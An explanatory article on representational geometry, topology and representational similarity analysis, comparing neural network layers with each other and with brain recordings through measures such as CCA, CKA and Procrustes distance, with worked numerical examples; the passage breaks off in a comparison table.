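# Representational geometry and topology as tools for understanding neural networks

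## What is the geometry of a representation?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The input passes through a series of stages called layers. Each layer is made up of units, which many researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain, and each unit produces one number, its activity. A typical unit multiplies the activities of the units before it by factors called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly makes small adjustments to them, using a huge number of examples, until the outputs are good.

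Representational geometry and topology are ways of describing what goes on between input and output. Both begin by treating all the activities in a layer as the coordinates of one point. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* has a toy version with only three units, in which inputs about cats produce, on average, the activities 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Such a list is an activation vector. It marks a spot in a room: 0.8 metres along one wall, no distance along the other, 0.35 metres up. Actual layers have hundreds or thousands of units and so hundreds or thousands of axes, which nobody can picture, but the school formula for distance carries over. For activation vectors x and y in a layer of n units it is

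d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²].

If we show the network a thousand photographs and record the activation vector each one produces at the same layer, we get a cloud of a thousand points, with 499,500 distances between pairs. The cloud is the layer's representation of those photographs, and the distances and angles within it are the representational geometry. Researchers usually put the distances in a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix. If the dog photographs lie close together and the lorries lie far from them, then dogs produce similar activity at that layer and lorries produce quite different activity, whatever any one unit is doing. "Representation" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It refers only to the cloud, whether or not the rest of the network uses it.

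### Why networks are opaque

We need tools to understand neural networks because the networks are opaque. A person can have the complete description of a network and still have no idea what it has learned or why it gave a particular answer. Anyone with the network's file can read every weight and record every activity for any input. With ordinary software, that would be enough, at least in principle, because a reviewer can go through the paths in the code one by one. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* notes that this kind of review has been much more limited for neural networks. A weight is just a factor between two units. There may be billions of weights, none has a label, and what the network has learned lies in their joint effect.

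OpenAI's example is an image model that tells frying pans from woks. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of examples of units active together and drew a map of them, the "activation atlas" of the title. Much of what it showed was unsurprising, such as frying pans being squarish and woks being rounder and deeper. But noodles also counted towards "wok", and adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the model 45% of the time. Nothing in the file of weights is labelled as noodles, and the researchers found the shortcut by looking at the units' activity.

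### Single units or the whole population

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty earlier, when they could record only a few cells at once. Their classical tool was the tuning curve, a plot of one neuron's firing rate against some property of the stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, take the standard example from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed edges to cats and found that many neurons in the visual cortex fire most for one orientation and less and less on either side of it. Because the curve is bell-shaped, an edge tilted 20 degrees to the left of the preferred orientation produces the same firing rate as one tilted 20 degrees to the right. Nobody can tell the two apart from this neuron alone, but they can by also recording a second neuron with a different preferred orientation.

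In other parts of the brain, tuning curves are messier. Many neurons show mixed selectivity, meaning their firing depends on several things at once. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021), a review of work on both brains and artificial networks, lists this among the difficulties that make simple tuning analyses inadequate. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also connects the shift toward studying populations of neurons with the rise of electrode arrays, fine probes and calcium imaging, which all record many neurons at once. According to *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), Yuste proposed in 2015 that ensembles or circuits of neurons might be the brain's functional units, and Saxena and Cunningham named the idea the "neural population doctrine" in 2019. On this view, the object of study is the pattern of activity across all the neurons, and each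 neuron supplies one coordinate of that pattern.

The number of possible activity patterns grows rapidly as neurons are added. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* reports that far fewer quantities than there are neurons often suffice to describe the activity. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025), two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard was mostly red or mostly green while electrodes recorded neurons in a region that prepares movements. Averaged over trials, some neurons ramped steadily up or down, but most had odd time courses that differed from neuron to neuron, and researchers commonly took this variety as a sign of complicated dynamics. Genkin and colleagues fitted a model in which one hidden quantity, the state of the decision, drives every neuron, and each neuron has its own tuning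 curve to that quantity. The model fitted the great majority of the cells, so one process moving along a single curve in the space of all the neurons could explain their varied time courses.

Chung and Abbott also apply the population view to artificial networks. They conclude that these networks are a good testbed for population-level tools, because interpreting them poses the same challenge as interpreting the brain. Critics had long complained that modeling the brain with an artificial network just replaces one complicated system with another, and Chung and Abbott agree that both are hard to interpret.

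Researchers still dispute whether single units in artificial networks deserve the same distrust. Some early evidence came from interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activations inside a running network, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) describes one of the simplest kinds. Researchers deleted units from image classifiers, singly and in groups, and found that losing the easily interpreted ones, such as "cat neurons", hardly hurt performance. Other units seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous one responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units represents unrelated concepts with the same units.

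In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity its "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata thinks the car-and-animal neuron detects pointy things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support the argument in a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, its loss, the usual measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about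 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

The argument for studying populations because single units are uninterpretable is therefore much weaker, but it was never the only argument. Shone and Dunlap themselves report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom the Hindustan Times quotes as a sceptic, worries about how neurons act in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects may do something quite unexpected when it fires together with another.

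Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the tuning curves of all the neurons together determine the geometry, but that quite different sets of tuning curves can produce the same geometry. Knowing only the distances between activity patterns is therefore not enough to work out what each unit does.

### Stretching a ring and cutting it

Kriegeskorte and Wei use two neurons to show what a shape in activity space looks like. As a stimulus rotates, each neuron's activity rises and falls in a smooth wave, with one wave a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Plotting one neuron's activity against the other's gives a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, points on opposite sides are 2 apart, and points a quarter of the way around from each other are about 1.41 apart.

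Rotating the whole ring about its centre changes the activity that every stimulus produces in both neurons but leaves every distance the same, so distance is invariant to rotation. An invariance is a change to a representation that doesn't affect a given measure. Listing the units in a different order is another invariance of distance. Unit 17 needn't have the same role in two networks that start training from different random weights, but we can still compare the networks using a measure with these invariances. However, distances don't show which unit does what. That can matter because a unit's simple function (zeroing negative totals, say) acts on that unit alone, so rotating a network's activations will generally change what it computes unless the later weights change to compensate.

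If we stretch the ring to three times its width from east to west, north and south are still 2 apart, but north and east are now about 3.16 apart. South, which used to be the farthest marked point from north, is now the nearest. The geometry has changed a great deal, but the points still form one piece with one loop. Topology studies features that survive any amount of stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities.

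Removing a short arc from the loop leaves every straight-line distance between the remaining points unchanged, but the loop is no longer closed, so the walker has to turn back at the gap.

With real data, a cloud of a thousand points is, strictly speaking, a thousand separate pieces with no loops, so someone has to decide how close two points must be to count as joined. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2023) sets a threshold on the distances, which turns the cloud into a network of neighbours. If the threshold is too large, it bridges the gap in the cut ring and creates a loop where there is none. Persistent homology deals with this by trying every scale.

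Lin and Kriegeskorte give a reason to discard exact distances. They compare a representation to a storage room, where related things need to be together, which constrains their positions. Unrelated things only need to be apart, and many arrangements achieve that. Moving two stimuli farther apart gains nothing if they are already perfectly distinguishable. So the large distances may be accidents of one brain or one training run, while the pattern of neighbours reflects the layer's function. Lin and Kriegeskorte treat this as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that discarding the distances may remove what distinguishes two regions with different functions. As an example of topology identifying a shape in brain activity, they cite a study in which grid cells, which are active as an animal navigates, traced out a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

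The literature calls nearly all such shapes manifolds, but uses the word in two senses. In mathematics, a manifold is a shape that looks like ordinary flat space when seen from close enough. The ring is a manifold because any short stretch of it looks like a piece of a line. A figure of eight is not, because it crosses itself. The crossing is also a practical problem, since two different stimuli produce identical activity there. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that adding one more neuron can lift one strand off the other, which makes the shape a manifold again. Neuroscientists use the word more loosely. Chung and Abbott say that the "manifolds" in real recordings often fail the mathematical definition, because of noise and because experiments sample so few stimuli. Their dog manifold is the cloud of responses to dogs of all breeds, sizes and viewing angles. A cloud that covers one category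 like this is called a class manifold. A feature manifold, which is closer to the mathematical sense, is the curve or surface that the activation vectors trace as one quantity, such as a date or a position, varies.

### Presence, shape and use

To find out what information a layer contains, researchers usually train a linear readout (or linear probe) on it. This is a weighted sum of the activities,

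s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

with the weights w and the constant b chosen so that s is, for instance, positive for dogs and negative for cats. The points where s equals zero form a flat boundary, a line if there are two units and a plane if there are three. If some flat boundary puts all the dogs on one side and all the cats on the other, the two classes are linearly separable. Two rings of different sizes, one inside the other, are not separable by any line. Add a third unit whose activity grows with distance from the centre, and a plane separates them easily.

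The restriction to weighted sums is deliberate. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that a single downstream neuron could plausibly read whatever a linear readout recovers. A sufficiently elaborate decoder would find too much, since it can extract an object's category even from early visual areas. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, later stages in a chain can only keep or lose information about the input. A deep layer therefore contains no information about a photograph that wasn't in the pixels, but the layers change how easily that information can be extracted.

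A successful readout supports the claim that a layer contains certain information, but the readout may be relying on a correlated property instead. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples, in an experiment where red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not. Activity that tracks only colour would appear to represent ripeness. Adding a variety that stays green when ripe would help separate the two. A failed linear readout does not show that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

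Saying that information has a certain shape claims more than saying that it can be read out. Suppose one layer places the twelve months around a ring, and another places them all equally far from one another. In both layers, a flat boundary can separate any one month from the other eleven, so linear readouts could identify the month perfectly from either. But only the ring places December next to January. Measuring the distances between months reveals this difference, while measuring readout accuracy does not.

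Neither result establishes that the network uses the information. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain area that carries information only because activity spills over from its neighbour, and that plays no part in the decision. Whether a network uses information is a causal question, and the best evidence comes from an intervention. In 1990 Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons in monkeys' brains that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. The equivalent test for the ring of months would be to move an activation vector one month along the ring without changing the input, and check whether the network's answer also moves by one month. If it does, the network is using the ring. If the answer doesn't change, the network may not use the ring, or it may have a second copy of the date somewhere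 else.

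## How does representational similarity analysis work?

To find out whether a second network, or a brain, arranges the months in the same ring as the first network, we can't simply match the two unit by unit. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, faced this problem when they wanted to test computational models against brain recordings. Nobody knows which unit in a model corresponds to which voxel, one of the small blocks of tissue into which a brain scanner divides its image, or whether any such pairing exists. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, doubts that neurons match up one to one even between two members of the same species. He compares their codes to fingerprints, which are unique to each person although everyone's fingers do the same job.

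Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without pairing their units. Researchers give both systems the same stimuli, compute a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) for each, and compare the RDMs. The rows and columns of an RDM stand for stimuli, so a network with two units and a brain region with two thousand voxels produce RDMs of the same size, with the entry for "cat and dog" in the same place. Kriegeskorte traces the idea to psychologists who studied judgements of similarity, and credits Laakso and Cottrell with using it on artificial networks in 2000.

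### From stimuli to a score

Researchers choose a set of stimuli, often around a hundred pictures, and record the activation vector that each one produces. They then measure the dissimilarity between every pair of vectors. With n stimuli there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 96 pictures give 4,560 numbers. The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is a square table that contains each number twice, once on each side of a diagonal of zeros. Some researchers record similarity instead, which makes the table a representational similarity matrix (RSM).

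In a small example, network A has two units, and its activation vectors are cat (5, 1), dog (4, 2), car (1, 5) and truck (2, 5). Network B has three units, and its vectors are cat (0, 0, 1), dog (1, 0, 1), car (5, 2, 1) and truck (5, 0, 1). We can't subtract a vector in B from a vector in A, because they have different numbers of components. But within each network, we can calculate the Euclidean distance between each of the six pairs of inputs and rank the distances from smallest to largest.

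| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car, truck | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 2 |
| cat, dog | 1.41 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| dog, truck | 3.61 | 3 | 4.00 | 3 |
| dog, car | 4.24 | 4 | 4.47 | 4 |
| cat, truck | 5.00 | 5 | 5.00 | 5 |
| cat, car | 5.66 | 6 | 5.39 | 6 |

The two orders differ by one swap. Spearman's rank correlation turns this into a score between −1 and 1. If D is the difference between a pair's two ranks and m is the number of pairs, the formula (when there are no ties) is

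ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / [m(m² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.943.

In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) compare only the order of the distances, because a brain scanner may distort their sizes. They therefore require a model to predict only which pairs are farther apart than others, not the exact distances. Other scores, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), keep more of the numerical detail.

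Even the choice of rank correlation can change which model scores highest. A crude model might predict that all animals are equally similar to each other and equally different from all objects, so many of its entries are tied. Nili and colleagues simulated data from a known model and scored several candidates. Two crude category models scored higher than the true one under Spearman's correlation, but the true model scored highest under tau-a, a version of Kendall's correlation. Tau-a is the number of pairs of table entries that the two systems rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In our example, 14 pairs are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, so tau-a is 13/15, or about 0.87.

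### Chance and the noise ceiling

To test how easily a score of 0.943 could arise by chance, the usual method keeps network A's table fixed, shuffles the names of the stimuli in network B, and recomputes the score. Shuffling the six distances independently would be wrong because they are not independent, since moving the cat changes three of them. Four stimuli have only 24 possible orderings, and two of those reach 0.943: the correct labelling and the one that exchanges cat with car and dog with truck. The probability of scoring this high by chance is therefore 2/24, or about 8%, which is above the customary 5% threshold. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 stimuli for this test.

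They also say that beating chance is a very low bar for a model of the brain, since many models will explain something. To test whether one model is better than another, they compare the two models' scores across people if there are at least 12. With fewer, they repeatedly draw a new sample from the stimuli, allowing repeats, and check how consistently the same model scores higher.

Even the true model would not score 1, because scans are noisy and people's brains differ. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score the true model would get on the data at hand. Nili and colleagues estimate it as a range. For the upper end, they average everybody's RDMs and correlate the average with each person's own RDM. This estimate is too high because the average includes that person's noise. For the lower end, they leave that person out of the average. This estimate is too low because an average over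 few people is noisy. A model that scores below the range leaves something in the data unexplained. If a model reaches the range but the range is low, the experimenters need better measurements before they can find out what is wrong with the model.

### Which distance?

Many brain studies use correlation distance rather than the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance of our example. Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors, computed across the units. It is 0 when the two patterns rise and fall together perfectly, 1 when they are uncorrelated and 2 when they are exact opposites. Doubling every activation in one pattern, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the distance.

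In network B, the choice of distance measure changes whether dog is nearer to cat or truck. Dog is much nearer to cat by Euclidean distance (1, versus 4 to truck), but nearer to truck by correlation distance (0.35, versus 0.50 to cat). This is because the middle unit is lowest for both dog and truck, and correlation distance is largely unaffected by how much more strongly the first unit responds to truck. Correlation distance doesn't work at all in network A, because any two patterns across two units correlate at exactly 1 or −1, or have no defined correlation if the units in either pattern are equal.

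Correlation distance suits recordings whose overall strength varies for uninteresting reasons, while Euclidean distance suits cases where strength may carry information. But a weak response that is almost entirely noise can still be far from all the others by correlation distance. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, notes that researchers commonly prefer correlation distance because it makes different systems easier to compare, but that nobody has settled whether this is a good enough reason.

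Noise also generally makes distances too large. Two recordings of the same stimulus differ slightly, so the measured distance between them is above zero even though the true distance is zero. Nili and colleagues correct for this by using one half of the data to find the direction in which two stimuli differ and the other half to measure the difference along it. The errors then cancel on average, although individual results can be negative. Measuring distances relative to the noise also helps. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* treats a linear readout as a view of the geometry along one direction, whereas the full table of distances, once the noise is equal in all directions, captures the information available along any of them. Other researchers alter the distances on purpose. For example, Lin (2023) does this in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains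 and Beyond* to emphasise which stimuli are neighbours.

### Deep networks and the visual cortex

RSA soon proved useful for comparing species. Kriegeskorte reviews work on the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a brain area important for recognising objects. Researchers had recorded from single cells in monkeys and scanned humans, using the same pictures for both. The monkey and human RDMs were correlated, and in both species the pictures clustered into categories. Several computational models failed to reproduce this clustering, and Kriegeskorte suspected that a successful model would need explicit training on categories or semantic features.

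*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) tested 37 model representations on 96 colour pictures of isolated objects, including faces, bodies, animals and artefacts. Most of the models used features designed by hand or learned without category labels. One was a deep convolutional network, an image classifier that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. It had been trained on 1.2 million labelled images. Its match to human IT, measured by tau-a, rose from 0.03 at the first layer to 0.24 at the seventh, then fell to 0.13 at the final layer, which has one unit for each of the 1,000 labels. The best alternative, a combination of 27 other models, reached 0.17. The seventh layer fell just short of the noise ceiling, which ran from 0.26 to 0.48.

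Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then trained readouts to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. They combined these readouts with the network's layers, choosing the weights to fit the brain data, and got 0.38 on held-out pictures. That is within the ceiling, but they had used brain data to build the model. The same procedure did not improve the 27 other models, which suggests that those models lacked the necessary features altogether. The deep network differed from its rivals in both architecture and amount of labelled training, so results from this one network can't show how much each contributed to its advantage.

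*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) tested thousands of networks on a harder set of pictures. The 5,760 images showed animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables in many positions, sizes and poses, against unrelated backgrounds. Electrodes in two macaques recorded from 168 sites in IT. Among networks with randomly chosen designs, those that were better at recognising objects also predicted the monkeys' neural responses better, with a correlation of 0.55. Among networks that the researchers had optimised for recognition, the correlation was 0.78. The researchers had not used brain data to choose these designs, so the result was evidence that learning to recognise objects makes a network's representation more like the brain's.

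Yamins and colleagues then built a better recogniser, whose top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. A hypothetical model given every picture's category did worse, so categories alone could not explain the result. The RDM of the predicted activity also came very close to the noise ceiling. Unlike in the plain RSA of our example, the researchers first fitted a weighted sum of the network's units to the monkey's responses at each site, then computed the RDM from those fitted predictions. The fit can stretch directions that matter in the brain and shrink the others. But it generalised to categories that the researchers had left out of the fitting, which counts against memorisation.

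Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) weakened the case for ranking networks by how well they match the brain and treating the winner as the best theory of vision, which the earlier results had encouraged. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, they made controlled comparisons among 224 models and found that many predicted brain activity about equally well even though their representations clearly differed. They suspect that the standard methods of linking models to brains are too flexible. If very different networks get the same high score, we can't use the score to tell which of them works like the brain. Even matching RDMs need not mean that two systems compute the same thing.

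One possible explanation is that the score depends on a small part of each network. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reduced each network to fewer than ten dimensions, keeping those most widely shared with other networks, and found that this changed the networks' similarity to human brain scans very little. Two networks could therefore differ in all their other dimensions and still match the brain equally well.

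### How the choice of stimuli shapes the result

Our four stimuli were two animals and two vehicles, and that choice raised the correlation considerably. Suppose two networks are alike only in that both place the two animals closer together, and the two vehicles closer together, than any animal is to any vehicle. The two within-group distances are then the two smallest in both networks. Even if the rest of the order is random, Spearman's correlation averages 0.69 and can't fall below 0.37. A high score on such a set may therefore show only that both networks make one obvious distinction. To learn whether they represent animals similarly, we would need to compare the distances among many animals.

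The 96 images in the 2014 study had a milder version of this problem. The human faces were nearly all frontal and about the same size, so several models grouped them together merely because the images looked alike. Animal faces were a better test because human and monkey IT group them with human faces despite differences in shape, colour and pose, but the models without extensive training on labels did not. Without the animal faces, those models would have seemed more similar to the brain than they were.

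In *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans, using both real-world and artificial objects. For real-world objects, the networks could fully capture the representation in lower visual areas but not in higher ones. For artificial objects, they couldn't fully capture it in either lower or higher areas. The same brain circuits process both kinds of object, so a good match on real-world objects doesn't establish that a network sees as people do. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* raises the same concern about studies that fit a model to brain responses, since researchers often fit and test the model on one kind of picture, such as photographs of natural objects.

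Kriegeskorte recommends using many varied stimuli and treating each one separately, without sorting them into categories beforehand. This leaves less time to repeat each stimulus, so each measurement is noisier. The choice of what to record also affects the result. Kieval describes an analysis of human IT in which the researchers kept the voxels that responded most strongly to pictures. As they included more voxels, the categories in the RDM became less distinct, and at 10,000 voxels the division between faces and bodies had almost disappeared. The extra voxels may have added only noise, but a researcher who expects to find categories can also stop adding voxels while the categories are still distinct.

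### Human judgements

Researchers can also build an RDM from people's ratings of how similar two things look, instead of from activity. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used such ratings to compare people with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. The stimuli were 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. The models rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9, and the researchers compared the results with existing human ratings.

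Two people might both notice colour and shininess but weight them differently, which would lower the correlation between their tables even though they perceive the same properties. Sanders and colleagues therefore also used multidimensional scaling, which places each item at a point so that the distances between points reproduce the order of the ratings as closely as possible. They built an eight-dimensional space for each model, then rotated and rescaled it to line up with the human one. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rocks' positions correlated with the human positions at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but at only 0.32 for red or green hue. With ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so GPT-4o's ratings did contain information about hue that the eight-dimensional space had not captured well.

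The researchers also tried to predict how people who had learned ten rock categories would classify 120 of the rocks. They used a standard psychological model in which a rock tends to go into the category whose remembered examples lie closest to it. The spaces built from similarity ratings by GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout predicted people's answers better than the space built from people's own ratings. Most pairs had received only one or two human ratings, whereas the models had rated every pair. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models supply a less noisy version of human perception. However, their evidence comes from the models' answers, and a model could give human-like ratings without any one of its layers having the geometry those ratings imply.

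### Finding the dimensions behind the similarities

Plain RSA can't say why two things are similar. A table may show that a dog is closer to a cow than to a car, and the reason could be that both are alive, that both are natural, or something nobody has thought of. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, look for the reasons by splitting a similarity matrix into a small number of dimensions. Each item i gets a score wᵢₖ on each dimension k, which can't be negative, and the method chooses the scores so that

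sᵢⱼ ≈ wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + … + wᵢᵣwⱼᵣ

comes as close as possible to the measured similarity of items i and j. Suppose the dog scores 3 on a dimension for animals and 1 on a dimension for size, the cow scores 3 and 2, and the car scores 0 and 2. The similarity of dog and cow is then 9 + 2 = 11, nearly all of it from being animals, while that of dog and car is 0 + 2 = 2. Because no score is negative, dimensions can only add to a similarity and never cancel each other out, which makes them easier to interpret.

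To choose the number of dimensions, r, Mahner and colleagues hide some entries of the table, fit the rest with different values of r, and keep the value that best predicts the hidden entries. They applied the method to human judgements, word associations, brain recordings and the activations of an image-and-text network. The number of dimensions ranged from 2 to 268, depending on the dataset. In the datasets with nearly complete tables, the dimensions typically accounted for 88% of the variation in similarity.

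The method also makes it easier to test whether a layer represents a particular property. To test for size, RSA compares a table based on size alone with one that reflects everything the layer represents, so it can easily miss a minor property. Mahner and colleagues simulated similarities from known properties, added noise, and found that testing the matching dimension detected the properties at noise levels where RSA missed them. The method recovered dimensions less accurately when they were diffuse and overlapped heavily. Someone also has to decide what the highest-scoring items on each dimension have in common.

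## Which measures compare two networks, and what does each ignore?

Representational similarity analysis ignores which unit does what, and its rank correlations also ignore the exact sizes of the distances. Other measures ignore different properties, so they can give different scores for the same two networks. Suppose four inputs produce the activation vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one network, and a second network produces the same vectors except that the first unit's activity is ten times as large. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives these two layers a score of 1, a perfect match, because it ignores the stretching of an axis. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is sensitive to that stretching and gives 0.71.

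The units of separately trained networks don't match up by number, so a measure has to ignore their order, but it can also ignore too much. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) give the example of mutual information, which measures how much one set of numbers reveals about another. Reversible changes to a layer don't affect it, so if every step in a network is reversible, any two layers get the same score, however much the network has rearranged the data between them.

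### Canonical correlation and its variants

The measures in this section start from two tables of activity, X and Y, one for each network, with one row per input and one column per unit. Both networks receive the same inputs but may have different numbers of units. Researchers first centre each table by subtracting each unit's average activity from its column.

CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has used up the smaller layer, which has p units. A common summary is the mean of the squared correlations:

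R² = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / p.

Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a unit's activity by ten leaves its correlations unchanged, and both correlations in our example are 1. CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation, meaning any combination of stretching, rotating and slanting that can be undone. Raghu and colleagues argued for this invariance in 2017. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so if we transform the activations by a matrix A and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A, the network's output stays the same.

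Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure invariant to invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every layer with at least as many independent units as there are inputs. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 independent units, for example, weighted sums of the units can produce any list of 1,000 numbers, including the activities of any unit in any other network. CCA therefore finds a perfect match between this layer and any layer of another network. Using more inputs would avoid the problem, but this may be impractical because some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are pictures in the training set.

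CCA also counts every direction equally, even those along which the activations hardly vary, which may be mostly noise. Two variants try to fix this. The first, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), from Raghu and colleagues, keeps the directions in each layer that account for the most variance, enough to reach a threshold of usually 99% of the total, and runs CCA on those. In our stretched square, the first unit accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA discards the second unit. The score is still 1, because the remaining direction has a perfect match in the original square.

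Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps all the correlations but gives them different weights:

ρ_PW = (α₁ρ₁ + … + αₚρₚ) / (α₁ + … + αₚ).

The weight αᵢ is larger when the i-th weighted sum lines up with more of the layer's original activity. PWCCA calculates αᵢ by adding up absolute values unit by unit, so rotating the layer can change the result. According to Kornblith and colleagues, if PWCCA squared those values and the correlations, it would equal the share of X's variance that ordinary linear regression can predict from the units of Y.

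### CKA, Procrustes and nearest neighbours

Like RSA, linear CKA compares two tables of similarities between inputs. To get the similarity of two inputs, we multiply their activities unit by unit and add up the products. This gives a table K for the first network and a table L for the second, and CKA is

CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²),

with each sum running over all pairs of inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables and lists CKA among the most widely used measures. We can also calculate it from the units. If ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a table M, then

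CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

In our example, YᵀX has 40 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, XᵀX has 4 and 4, and YᵀY has 400 and 4. The score is therefore (40² + 4²) / (√(4² + 4²) × √(400² + 4²)), or about 0.71.

CKA ignores rotation and overall size, but not the stretching of one direction relative to another. Kornblith and colleagues show that it resembles a CCA in which each direction counts in proportion to the variance it accounts for. They also tested nonlinear versions, which give small distances more influence, but these gave similar results to the linear version in most of their experiments.

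Procrustes analysis moves the points themselves. It rotates (and if necessary reflects) one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, then adds up the squared distances that remain:

d² = min over rotations Q of ‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖\*.

Here ‖YᵀX‖\* is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX, which are 40 and 4 in our example. No rotation brings the square closer to its stretched copy, so each corner stays 9 units from its partner and d² is 4 × 81 = 324. Much of that distance comes from overall size, so researchers often rescale both clouds first. The comparison then gives ‖YᵀX‖\* / (‖X‖‖Y‖) = 0.77, the cosine of an angle of about 39 degrees. That angle is a shape distance, a kind of measure that Williams and colleagues brought to neural networks in 2021. It obeys the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from network A to network C is never longer than the distance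 from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so researchers can use it to place many networks on one map.

CKA uses the squares of those singular values, so large directions dominate it more than they dominate the Procrustes score. If the second unit of the stretched copy always outputs zero, the layer loses one of its two coordinates, and no readout can recover it. CKA drops only from 0.714 to 0.707, while the Procrustes score drops about ten times as far, from 0.774 to 0.707.

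Mutual nearest neighbours ignores large distances altogether. For each input i, we list its k nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists:

m = (1/n) × Σᵢ (number of shared neighbours of input i) / k.

With k = 2, each corner of our square has the two adjacent corners as neighbours. In the stretched copy, one adjacent corner is 2 away, the other is 20 away and the opposite corner is 20.1 away, so the neighbour lists are the same and m is 1. With more points inside the square, the stretching would change many of the lists. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for a hybrid from Huh and colleagues, which calculates CKA using only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks.

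The table adds a second copy of the square, rotated by 45 degrees without stretching. The measure in the last row pairs the units one to one so that their correlations are as high as possible, then averages those correlations.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Stretched copy | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall size | 0.71 | 1 |
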